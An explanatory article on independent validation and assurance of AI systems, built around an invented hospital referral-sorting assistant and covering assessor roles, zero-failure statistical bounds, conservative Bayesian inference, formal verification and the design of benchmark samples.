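# Independent assurance of AI system reliability: adversarial testing, risk estimates and assurance reports

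## What an independent validator does and who relies on the result

Independent validators test and review AI systems that other people built, to judge whether each system is fit for a stated use. Some work in a separate unit of the company that uses the system, as model validators in banks do. Others work for testing firms, nonprofit evaluators or government institutes. They report in writing, with evidence, how far someone can rely on a statement such as "this software misses fewer than one urgent case in a thousand". The company boards, regulators, buyers and insurers who read the report mostly lack the time, skill or access to check the statement themselves.

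### A hospital's referral assistant

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A hospital receives 20,000 referral letters a month from family doctors, and 1,000 of them are for patients who need an urgent appointment. A supplier offers the hospital an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from a huge amount of text. The assistant marks each referral urgent or routine and writes a short summary for the specialist.

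The hospital's board has set two tolerances, which are the highest failure rates it will accept as the decision-maker. The assistant may mark at most 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals as routine, and may omit an important fact from at most 3 in 100 summaries. At those limits, it would misfile an average of one urgent patient and produce 600 defective summaries a month. The board is stricter about misfiled referrals because a patient with a suspected cancer may simply wait if labelled routine, whereas a specialist with a defective summary can still open the original letter.

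It matters which referrals an error rate is measured against. Suppose the supplier advertised that only 1 in 1,000 of *all* referrals are urgent cases wrongly marked routine. That is 20 patients a month out of 1,000 urgent ones, or twenty times the tolerance. An assistant that marked every letter routine would be right 95 per cent of the time and miss every urgent patient. The board's wording also has a gap, because an assistant that marked everything urgent would meet the first tolerance but be useless for sorting. A good validator would raise this gap before testing.

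Validators also need a claim, meaning a statement about the system precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. "The current version marks at most 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals as routine, on letters from family doctors to this hospital" is precise enough, but "The assistant is safe and accurate" is too vague. A claim applies only under its operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, settings and software version for which it is made.

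### Validation, evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

Writers on AI use these five words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. For the referral assistant they come apart as follows.

| Term | What someone does | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Measures how often the assistant marks urgent referrals routine | A figure, with no verdict attached |
| Validation | Tests and reviews whether the assistant is fit to sort this hospital's letters | A judgement about that use, usually with limits on it |
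| Audit | Compares the system, or the supplier's records, with requirements fixed beforehand, such as a rule that staff retest every new version | A finding on each requirement |
| Certification | Decides, as an outside body, that the assistant meets a written standard | A formal statement of conformity |
| Assurance | Gathers enough evidence to reach a conclusion about the supplier's claim, for someone else to rely on | A report with reasons |

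Evaluation is the broadest of the five. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations running them.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines validation as confirmation that a claim is *plausible* for a specific intended use, and verification as confirmation that a claim is *true*. Verification suits claims about past events, while validation suits claims about future use. For example, a validator can verify that the supplier ran the tests it reports, but can conclude at most that the evidence makes it plausible the assistant will stay within tolerance next winter.

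Researchers use "audit" in different senses. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use it only for checks on a system's outcomes, done mostly after release and to find faults. They use "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. Brundage and colleagues, for example, include governance records and staff interviews in their audits. The scope of the work is therefore a better guide than the label to what an audit covers.

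ISO/IEC use "certification" more narrowly than advertisers do. They reserve the term for an outside body's statement that a product meets a standard, and call a supplier's statement about its own product a declaration. Certification is not in itself a legal guarantee.

XRB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014) is New Zealand's edition of the international assurance standard. It defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of readers other than the party responsible for the subject. The definition excludes consulting and "agreed-upon procedures", in which an assessor carries out a list of checks and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. A laboratory that runs the supplier's chosen test letters through the assistant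 and sends back a spreadsheet has done something useful, but it has not given the hospital assurance under this definition.

### Who makes the claim, who assesses it and who reads the report

ISO/IEC standards classify assessors by their stake in the system being assessed. A first party provides the system, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. For the assistant, the supplier's test department is a first party, the hospital's clinical safety team is a second party, and a university laboratory with no stake in either organisation is a third party.

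An outside consultant who acts both on behalf of the supplier and under its control still counts as a first party. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users' interests.

Kim and colleagues define third-party assessment more loosely, as assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This could include someone from another team in the same company. The term "third party" is better reserved for an assessor outside both the organisation that built the system and the one that uses it. Validation requires only that the validators did not build the system, so a bank's in-house validators can be independent validators without being third parties.

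Any assurance engagement has three roles. Someone is responsible for the system and makes a claim about it, someone assesses the claim, and someone else relies on the conclusion. In the simplest case these are the supplier, the validator and the hospital's board. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that the assessor may be hired by the claimant, by those relying on the conclusion, or by both together, and must demonstrate independence in every case.

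Either the supplier or the validator may do the measuring. In what XRB calls an attestation engagement, the supplier would measure its own miss rate and the validator would conclude whether the published figure is materially wrong. In a direct engagement, the validator measures the rate and reports it. A hospital should want to know which kind it has bought, because in an attestation engagement the supplier probably chose the test letters.

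Assessors also need to know who will read the report. If the readers aren't known at the outset, for instance because the supplier will post the report on its website, ICAEW advises accepting the work only if the assessor can identify a typical reader, because otherwise the assessor can't tell which criteria are suitable. For example, three defective summaries in 100 may be tolerable if a hospital's specialists always open the original letter, but may be reckless if they rely on the summary alone.

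Sometimes the claimant and the reader belong to the same organisation. If the hospital's own engineers had built the assistant, managers would be making a claim to their own board. ICAEW consider this workable but risky for the assessor, because the client may hope to transfer the entire risk of a false statement to the assessor. They address this with an engagement letter that sets out who bears that risk.

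Kim and colleagues envisage an assessor who works with the builders throughout to reduce risks, which conflicts somewhat with the accountants' view of the role. An assessor who redesigns the assistant's instructions in March and judges them in June is assessing their own work, which accountants call the self-review threat. ICAEW would let an assessor criticise a draft but not design or prepare anything they will later assess. That seems the right limit, although it will be hard to maintain in a long engagement.

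### Why validators try to refute the claim

An independent validator can check the developer's tests or apply its own methods. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first approach confirmation. The validator checks whether the developer carried out its tests properly and drew conclusions that the evidence supports, and may rerun the tests to see whether the results match. The Forum calls the second approach robustness assessment, which includes deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

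Replicating a developer's tests can expose errors in how the developer ran them, or show that results change a lot with small changes in wording that nobody had tried. Replication cannot easily reveal an assumption built into both the system and its tests.

Suppose the supplier's engineers assumed that doctors explain the urgency of a case in the body of the letter. They designed the assistant around such letters, collected similar ones for testing, and told the clinicians who prepared the answer key to read the body of each letter. The assistant does very well on this test. But a letter might read like a routine request and have one alarming blood result in a table at the end. The test either left out such letters or listed "routine" as the correct answer. Another thousand letters from the same source would add a thousand passes without testing the assumption, and a validator who replicated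 the test faithfully would make the same mistake. A validator trying to show the claim false would start by asking where else in a letter the urgency might appear.

The main argument for refutation is that a test supports a claim to the extent that the claim could have failed it, and developers tend to write tests they expect their system to pass, mostly without any intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues add that developers pursue speed and market position, which puts pressure on their safety staff to narrow the scope of testing or sign off early. They also say that close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite government institutes in Britain and the United States whose pre-release testing found safety problems that developers then fixed. Those cases show that outsiders find problems, but they can't show how many the outsiders missed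 or whether a second team inside the company would have found the same ones.

To refute a claim about a failure rate, the validator has to find the kinds of letter on which the assistant fails and work out how often such letters arrive. One misfiled urgent letter would disprove the claim that the assistant never errs, but it is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the validator reports failures without showing how often such letters arrive, the supplier can fairly dismiss them as rare.

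Searching for failures also costs more than checking someone else's work, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from any dangerous level of capability. The Forum represents companies that undergo these assessments, so it has an interest in the cheaper kind, but it is fair to match the depth of an assessment to the risk. For the referral assistant, confirmation would be a sensible first week's work, but it would not be enough on its own because a miss would delay a cancer diagnosis.

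Engineers reached similar conclusions long before language models. In independent verification and validation, a team separate from the developers examines critical software. NASA set up its programme for this in 1993, following recommendations from the National Research Council and from the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the committee first had to define its terms, because usage already varied across industry and NASA had coined terms of its own.

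Banking supplied the most developed version of the idea. Banks use statistical models to approve loans and measure risk, and they face model risk: the chance of harm or loss from a model that is wrong, or from a sound one that people use wrongly. US regulators made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for managing it in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the OCC being the agency that supervises national banks. They defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions *and produce appropriate changes*. (Regulators replaced the text in 2026 but kept the principle.)

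Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and are paid according to the quality of their criticism. Competence means technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. To have influence, validators need explicit authority to dispute the developers' work and a superior with enough standing to get problems fixed. The regulators suggested looking for recorded cases in which validation had changed a model or its use.

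The regulators considered developers an important source of information, but said a bank can't treat them as an objective source or as the only one. They also considered users unreliable critics, because users seldom object to an error that works in their favour. The regulators let developers do some of the validation work, since they didn't see separation as an end in itself, but an independent party had to review that work critically and do more of its own.

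By this standard, in-house and outside validators have opposite weaknesses. An in-house validator may be able to block a release but may also work alongside the people who wanted it. An outside validator is separate from the supplier but lacks authority, since nobody at the supplier has to act on the report. The outside validator's influence therefore has to come from readers who will refuse to deploy, license, buy or insure the system because of what the report contains.

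### What each reader has to decide

The hospital's board must decide whether to deploy the assistant, and it can also choose to limit its use. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to bar a model with significant deficiencies, or allow it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject it if they couldn't be fixed. The hospital could likewise let the assistant write summaries while nurses go on sorting the letters. To choose, the board needs to know how high the failure rate could be, given the evidence, and whether that exceeds the rate it will tolerate. It would also help to know how often the nurses misfile an urgent letter now, but many hospitals probably don't have that figure.

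A regulator decides whether to demand a correction, restrict a use or take no action. The same evidence can lead the board and the regulator to different decisions. If a small test neither supports nor contradicts the supplier's claim, the board has a good reason to wait, while the regulator may have no grounds to intervene. Brundage and colleagues note that governments seldom conduct audits themselves, so a regulator will often rely on a report that someone else commissioned for another purpose.

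A buyer must decide whether to sign a contract, and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues expect shared independent assessments to spare buyers the cost of investigating each system alone, and to help them show later that they took reasonable care, at a time when courts have not settled what reasonable care with AI involves. Both benefits depend on the buyer's operating conditions matching those in the assessment. A second hospital, with different family doctors and more handwritten letters, can't just rely on the first hospital's result. If another company built the underlying language model, the supplier doesn't control everything it sells, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the supplier is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

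Some insurers have responded to uncertainty about the risk by excluding harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues believe that audits could persuade these insurers to cover such harm again by supplying standardised data on risk. They point to cyber insurance, which struggled until standard security assessments existed. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but this is a forecast from advocates of auditing, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems. To decide whether to offer cover and at what premium, an insurer needs to estimate how many failures to expect, what each will cost, and whether one fault could cause failures in the same week at every hospital that uses the assistant. A certificate that the assistant is within tolerance helps little with this, because an assistant that misfiles 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals would earn the same certificate as one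 that misfiles 1 in 10,000.

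## How much failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a validator runs urgent referral letters from the hospital's past records through the assistant, and it marks every one urgent. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have passed by chance. The more letters the validator tested, the lower the highest plausible miss rate is.

### The zero-failure bound

Call the true miss rate p. The assistant gets one urgent letter right with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, it gets n letters in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which a clean run that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

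(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p and the bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean letters, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Supporting the board's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean letters (2,995 by the exact formula).

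The 3,000 letters must all be urgent. An ordinary batch of 3,000 referrals contains only about 150 urgent ones, and 150 clean results are consistent with a miss rate as high as 1 in 50. The board's tolerance for summaries is much easier to test because 99 summaries with no important omission are enough to support a limit of 3 in 100.

If the assistant misses some letters, the bound becomes the value of p that gives a 5 per cent chance of that many misses or fewer. For one miss the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, and each further miss adds another term.

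| Misses found | Urgent letters needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Time for the hospital to receive them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 | about 4,700 | nearly 5 months |
| 2 | about 6,300 | just over 6 months |
| 3 | about 7,800 | nearly 8 months |

The validator should choose a row before starting. Suppose it plans to test 3,000 letters, finds one miss, and continues to 4,700 hoping to find no more. An assistant exactly at the tolerance then has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

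A small test also fails many good systems. An assistant that misses 1 urgent letter in 2,000 has half the miss rate the board allows, yet it would have only a 22 per cent chance of handling 3,000 letters without a miss. With 7,800 letters and three misses allowed, its chance of passing would be about 46 per cent. A supplier with a decent product therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

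### Why testing can't reach very low rates

If the board wanted a miss rate of 1 in a million, the validator would need 3 million urgent letters with no misses, which is 250 years' worth at this hospital.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion). Software doesn't wear out, so it is either right or wrong on any given input, but its failures look random because inputs arrive unpredictably. At the required rate, the average wait for a single failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

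A popular shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. The fitted line implied that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

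Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. A program that handles one input a day in use, but a tenth of a second per input in testing, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The referral assistant is somewhat like this, since testers can run it on thousands of old letters overnight. But someone has to establish which letters were urgent, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging each answer often takes longer than producing it. For language models, labelled cases are probably scarcer than computing time.

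In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treated the problem as one of prediction. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again without failing. More generally, after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of a further failure-free period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If the same reasoning holds for letters, 3,000 failure-free letters give the hospital a 75 per cent chance of getting through next month's 1,000 urgent referrals without a miss, and a 20 per cent chance for the next 12,000, a year's worth.

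A supplier cannot assume that two mediocre systems will combine into one excellent one. If two assistants each miss 1 urgent letter in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same letter only once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one system makes a failure by the other more likely. For example, both assistants could easily miss a letter whose only alarming sign is a blood result in a table. Experiments with separately written programs found that duplication helped, but by much less than independence would imply. The validator would therefore have to measure how often the assistants fail together, and would again need 3 million letters to show that the rate is 1 in a million.

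Self-driving cars made the argument better known. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they match American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If there were one death, the one-failure equation would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just bound it, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

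These results mean that testing before release can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a million or one in a billion, though this hospital can test a claim of 1 in 1,000 in a few months. Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the wider system so that nobody has to depend on an extreme figure. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. A hospital could similarly have a nurse reread the letters marked routine, though the software would then save much less work.

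### What a prior adds

The 95 per cent in these bounds means that an assistant with a miss rate at or above the tolerance would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant is within tolerance. To calculate that probability, the validator needs Bayesian methods, which start from a *prior* (how likely each possible miss rate seemed before the test) and update it with the results.

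A prior can substitute for test cases. Littlewood and Strigini's formulas add one of the prior's two parameters to the observed test time, so a validator who trusts earlier evidence as much as 2,000 clean letters would need only about 1,000 more. This becomes a problem for very high reliability targets. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

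A prior can also contain claims that the assessor never meant to make. Suppose our validator is 90 per cent confident, from the supplier's record and a review of the design, that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. To do the calculation, the validator represents this belief with a convenient smooth curve, an exponential distribution. Under that curve, the chance of a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 is about one in ten billion, which is low enough for the assistant to pass before anyone tests it.

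Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to prevent this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method does not require assessors to specify a complete prior and supports only the most pessimistic claim that the evidence allows. Assessors state the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with those beliefs.

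For the referral assistant, the only stated belief is 90 per cent confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The worst prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000, where a clean run is least likely among the good rates. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where the assistant is out of tolerance but has the best chance of looking clean. After n clean letters, the probability that the assistant is within tolerance is at least:

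0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The validator's confidence that the assistant is good reaches 95 per cent after about 830 letters without a failure. A good assistant would have a 92 per cent chance of producing that many without failing and a bad one a 44 per cent chance, so the result is only modest evidence, and most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Starting from 80 per cent confidence, the validator would need about 1,730 letters to reach 95 per cent, and starting from 50 per cent, about 3,270.

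The method protects the board from the parts of the prior that nobody thought about, but if the 90 per cent is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. If the validator had been entitled to only 50 per cent confidence before testing, 830 letters without a failure would justify 68 per cent confidence.

A justified prior confidence of 90 per cent could come from the development method's record. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who starts with no opinion of a method and then sees it succeed n times out of n. The probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. The supplier would therefore need eight comparable products, all known to miss no more than 1 urgent letter in 10,000, and establishing that for a single product takes about 30,000 letters handled without a miss. Few suppliers of language-model products can have such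 a record, so a validator should be suspicious of a small test that relies on a confident prior.

Later work has extended the method. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how researchers applied it to self-driving cars and identified circumstances in which no amount of road testing could show the required safety. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. A hospital board may find this probability more useful than a bound on the failure rate, since its members mostly want to know whether patients will come to harm.

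### What has to stay the same

The zero-failure formula multiplies the same probability by itself n times, which is valid only if the cases are independent, the test letters match those the assistant will receive, and the system does not change.

Test results are not independent when the letters resemble one another. If 3,000 letters came from 300 templates, with ten near-copies of each, they might carry little more information than 300 letters, and the bound could be nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000. When validators design the sample, they can adjust for such clusters and for graders who mark a miss as a pass. The two 2022 papers on conservative inference show how to drop the assumption of independence.

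Matching the letters requires knowing the operational profile, which is how often each kind of letter arrives. Suppose the assistant misses 1 in 50 of the urgent letters whose only warning sign is in a table, and misses no others. If such letters make up 5 per cent of urgent referrals, the overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000. If a local laboratory changes its report format and the share rises to 10 per cent, the miss rate doubles, even though the software hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one setting to another. Weighting the results can correct for a known change in the mix, but not for a kind of letter missing from the sample.

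Updates are the hardest problem for products built on language models. Suppose the supplier moves the assistant to a newer model in the fourth month. The 3,000 clean letters bounded the old version's miss rate, but the equation does not link that rate to the new version's. Even for an ordinary bug fix, Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards. Replacing the underlying model is a much bigger change than a repair because it can alter how the assistant handles every letter.

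The validator can run the same 3,000 letters through the new version. If it misses none, the same bound applies, provided that the supplier has never seen the letters or adjusted the assistant in response to them. Once the supplier has used the misses to improve the product, the validator needs fresh letters. Only 1,000 urgent letters arrive each month, so if the supplier also updates monthly, fresh letters alone can never support a bound below about 3 in 1,000. The hospital could reasonably insist on a contract that fixes the version, or at least requires notice before it changes.

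A conservative prior can reduce the number of fresh letters needed. If the validator can defend 90 per cent confidence that the new version misses no more than 1 urgent letter in 10,000, 830 fresh letters are enough. But the old version's 3,000 clean letters don't justify that confidence, because they supported only a limit of 1 in 1,000.

### What proof can add

Formal verification avoids sampling. Someone states a property mathematically, and a person or program proves that the code has that property for every permitted input. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. The proof doesn't depend on an operational profile, because it covers rare inputs as fully as common ones.

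Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

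No fuzz test could establish this. A million random inputs without a crash would bound the probability of a crash at about 3 in a million for inputs drawn in the same way, but would be little evidence of safety against an attacker who picks the one input that causes a crash. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no such problems existed yet. Such problems now exist if the property to be proved is the narrow one of not crashing.

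Machine checking has largely answered one of their two objections to proof, that proofs can contain mistakes. The other still applies, because a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. The October proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simulated RISC-V chip, with a fixed memory budget and a model of the Linux operating system. The proofs also don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Some of these limits are already changing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux program on x86 chips, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

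As proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells formal verification, make this point in *The proof is in the spec*. "Does not crash" is easy to specify because it means the same thing for every program. "Sorts referrals safely" would require a mathematical definition of an urgent letter that covers every letter a doctor might write. But urgency depends on the patient's condition, and the letter is only evidence of that. Two patients could have identical letters even though only one has cancer. A proof would therefore need a mathematical model of how letters relate to illness, which nobody has.

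A hospital could settle for a definition based on the text alone, such as "a panel of specialists would call this letter urgent", but nobody can write that as a formula either. For many programs, checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is why a short specification can describe what a long program should do. Checking whether a letter is urgent is about as hard as sorting it in the first place, because anyone with an exact rule for recognising urgent letters could use it to sort them without the assistant.

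The software around the language model is a better target for proof. A validator could ask for proof that every incoming letter either receives a label or goes to a nurse, and that no letter disappears. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar properties for AI agents, such as checking a user's identity before giving access and getting human approval before an irreversible step. It adds that there are far more places to use agents than experts who can write such specifications. *The Missing Layer* (2026) likewise argues that translating human intentions into machine-checkable form has not yet matured into an engineering discipline.

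Proving even a modest property can rule out a class of failures. If laboratories flag critical blood results in a fixed data field, ordinary code can send every flagged letter to a nurse, whatever label the assistant gives it. A proof can show that the code always does so. The validator would still have to test the assistant on letters where the only warning is in a doctor's own words.

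## Measuring failure rates on sampled cases

A validator who checks a thousand of the assistant's summaries will probably find some that omit an important fact. The validator must then estimate how often this happens and how far out the estimate could be. Suppose the summaries come from 50 clinics, 20 from each, and a second language model grades each one as a pass or a failure. It fails 4 per cent of them, which is above the 3 per cent the board will accept. Some of those failures are grading mistakes, and correcting for them lowers the estimate to about 2.6 per cent, which is below the board's limit. The test is too imprecise to show whether the true failure rate is above or below 3 per cent.

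Official guidance on such tests is recent and partly unfinished. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, came out in February. In August NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, on how organisations can build their own evaluations, and took comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes,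 doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Two clinicians could interpret "omits an important fact" differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a penicillin allergy is important in a letter about a painful knee. The validator needs a written rule with examples, and should have two clinicians apply it separately to a pilot batch, revising the rule until they mostly agree. This must be done before the test, because anyone who can still change the definition after seeing the results can probably adjust it until the assistant passes.

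A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

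Those percentages are somewhat uncertain, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. Even so, a supplier who quotes a high score on a published medical benchmark has probably shown little about how well its system summarizes this hospital's letters.

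### Drawing the letters

The sample should follow the operational profile, and the simplest way to do this is to list every letter from the past few months and pick at random. Benchmark authors rarely do this. Bean and colleagues found some random sampling in 17.1 per cent of benchmarks, while about 39 per cent relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. They give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators, where the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on those questions is little evidence that a system can handle awkward numbers. Similarly, letters that a hospital keeps for teaching are likely to be clearer than average.

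If privacy rules require each clinic's consent, the validator could draw 50 clinics from the several hundred that refer patients and take 20 letters from each. A clinic's chance of selection should be proportional to the number of letters it sends, so that every letter is equally likely to be tested.

Letters from one clinic resemble each other. If a clinic's software puts the drug list in an odd place, the assistant may omit it from all 20 summaries, and the validator has then learned about one problem rather than twenty. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation, ρ. At 0, two summaries from the same clinic are no more alike than any other two, and at 1 a clinic's summaries all pass or all fail together. With m cases per clinic, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

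1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 letters per clinic and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 1,000 summaries therefore give about the same precision as 513 independent ones. Taking 10 letters from each of 100 clinics would have given the precision of about 690 independent summaries for the same amount of grading.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought this kind of adjustment from the social sciences to language-model tests, when most published scores had no error bars. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

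Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74 for school maths problems generated from templates. For programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was about 0.037. At 20 cases per source, 1,000 cases would give as much information as about 66 independent cases in the first setting and nearly 590 in the second. A validator therefore needs a pilot or earlier results to know how much information a sample gives. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems could predict, to within 3 per cent, how much concentrating the tasks on a few repositories would increase the spread of a typical new system's scores, as long as the test drew on at least two repositories. Qiu also found that picking repositories without regard to size shifted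 the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The factor of 1.95 would not apply if the 50 clinics were the only ones that refer to this hospital and the claim covered no others, because differences between clinics would then add no sampling error. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's introduction to AI 800-3, makes a similar distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Two systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital board almost always wants to know generalized accuracy, since it is buying the assistant to handle future letters.

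### Keeping the letters from the supplier

A supplier that has seen the test letters can unintentionally fit the assistant to them. Bean and colleagues note that when a benchmark becomes popular, developers gradually settle on methods that happen to suit it. A drop in scores on fresh questions of the same type suggests leakage, and researchers have found such drops on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Our validator could compare the assistant's results on letters that arrived last month with its results on letters old enough to have been in the training data, though a gap might also mean the mix of letters had changed.

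If the assistant runs on the supplier's servers, the first test run gives the supplier every confidential letter in the test. The hospital then needs either a contract that stops the supplier from keeping or using the letters, or a copy of the assistant on machines the supplier can't access. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a sealed environment. NIST says the first three tasks are in image analysis, so the programme can't yet help with referral letters.

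Test answers are hard to keep secret, even for careful people. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics with unpublished answers, and asked the contributors not to publish the answers soon. The team still couldn't rule out leakage, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

### Failing once and failing every time

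A language model can summarise the same letter differently on different occasions, so a single run may not be typical. Two assistants might each produce 3 defective summaries per 100 letters, one because it always fails on the same 3 letters and the other because it has a 3 per cent chance of failing on any letter. If the validator runs every letter five times, the first assistant will fail all five times on those 3 letters and never on the rest. The second will fail at least once on about 14 letters in 100, but will almost never fail all five times on the same letter.

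If the hospital ran each letter once, it would get 600 defective summaries a month from either assistant, but the remedies differ. Running every letter twice and comparing the summaries would expose most of the second assistant's omissions, but the first assistant would leave out the same fact both times. If the letters the first assistant fails on have something in common, though, the hospital can send those letters to a person.

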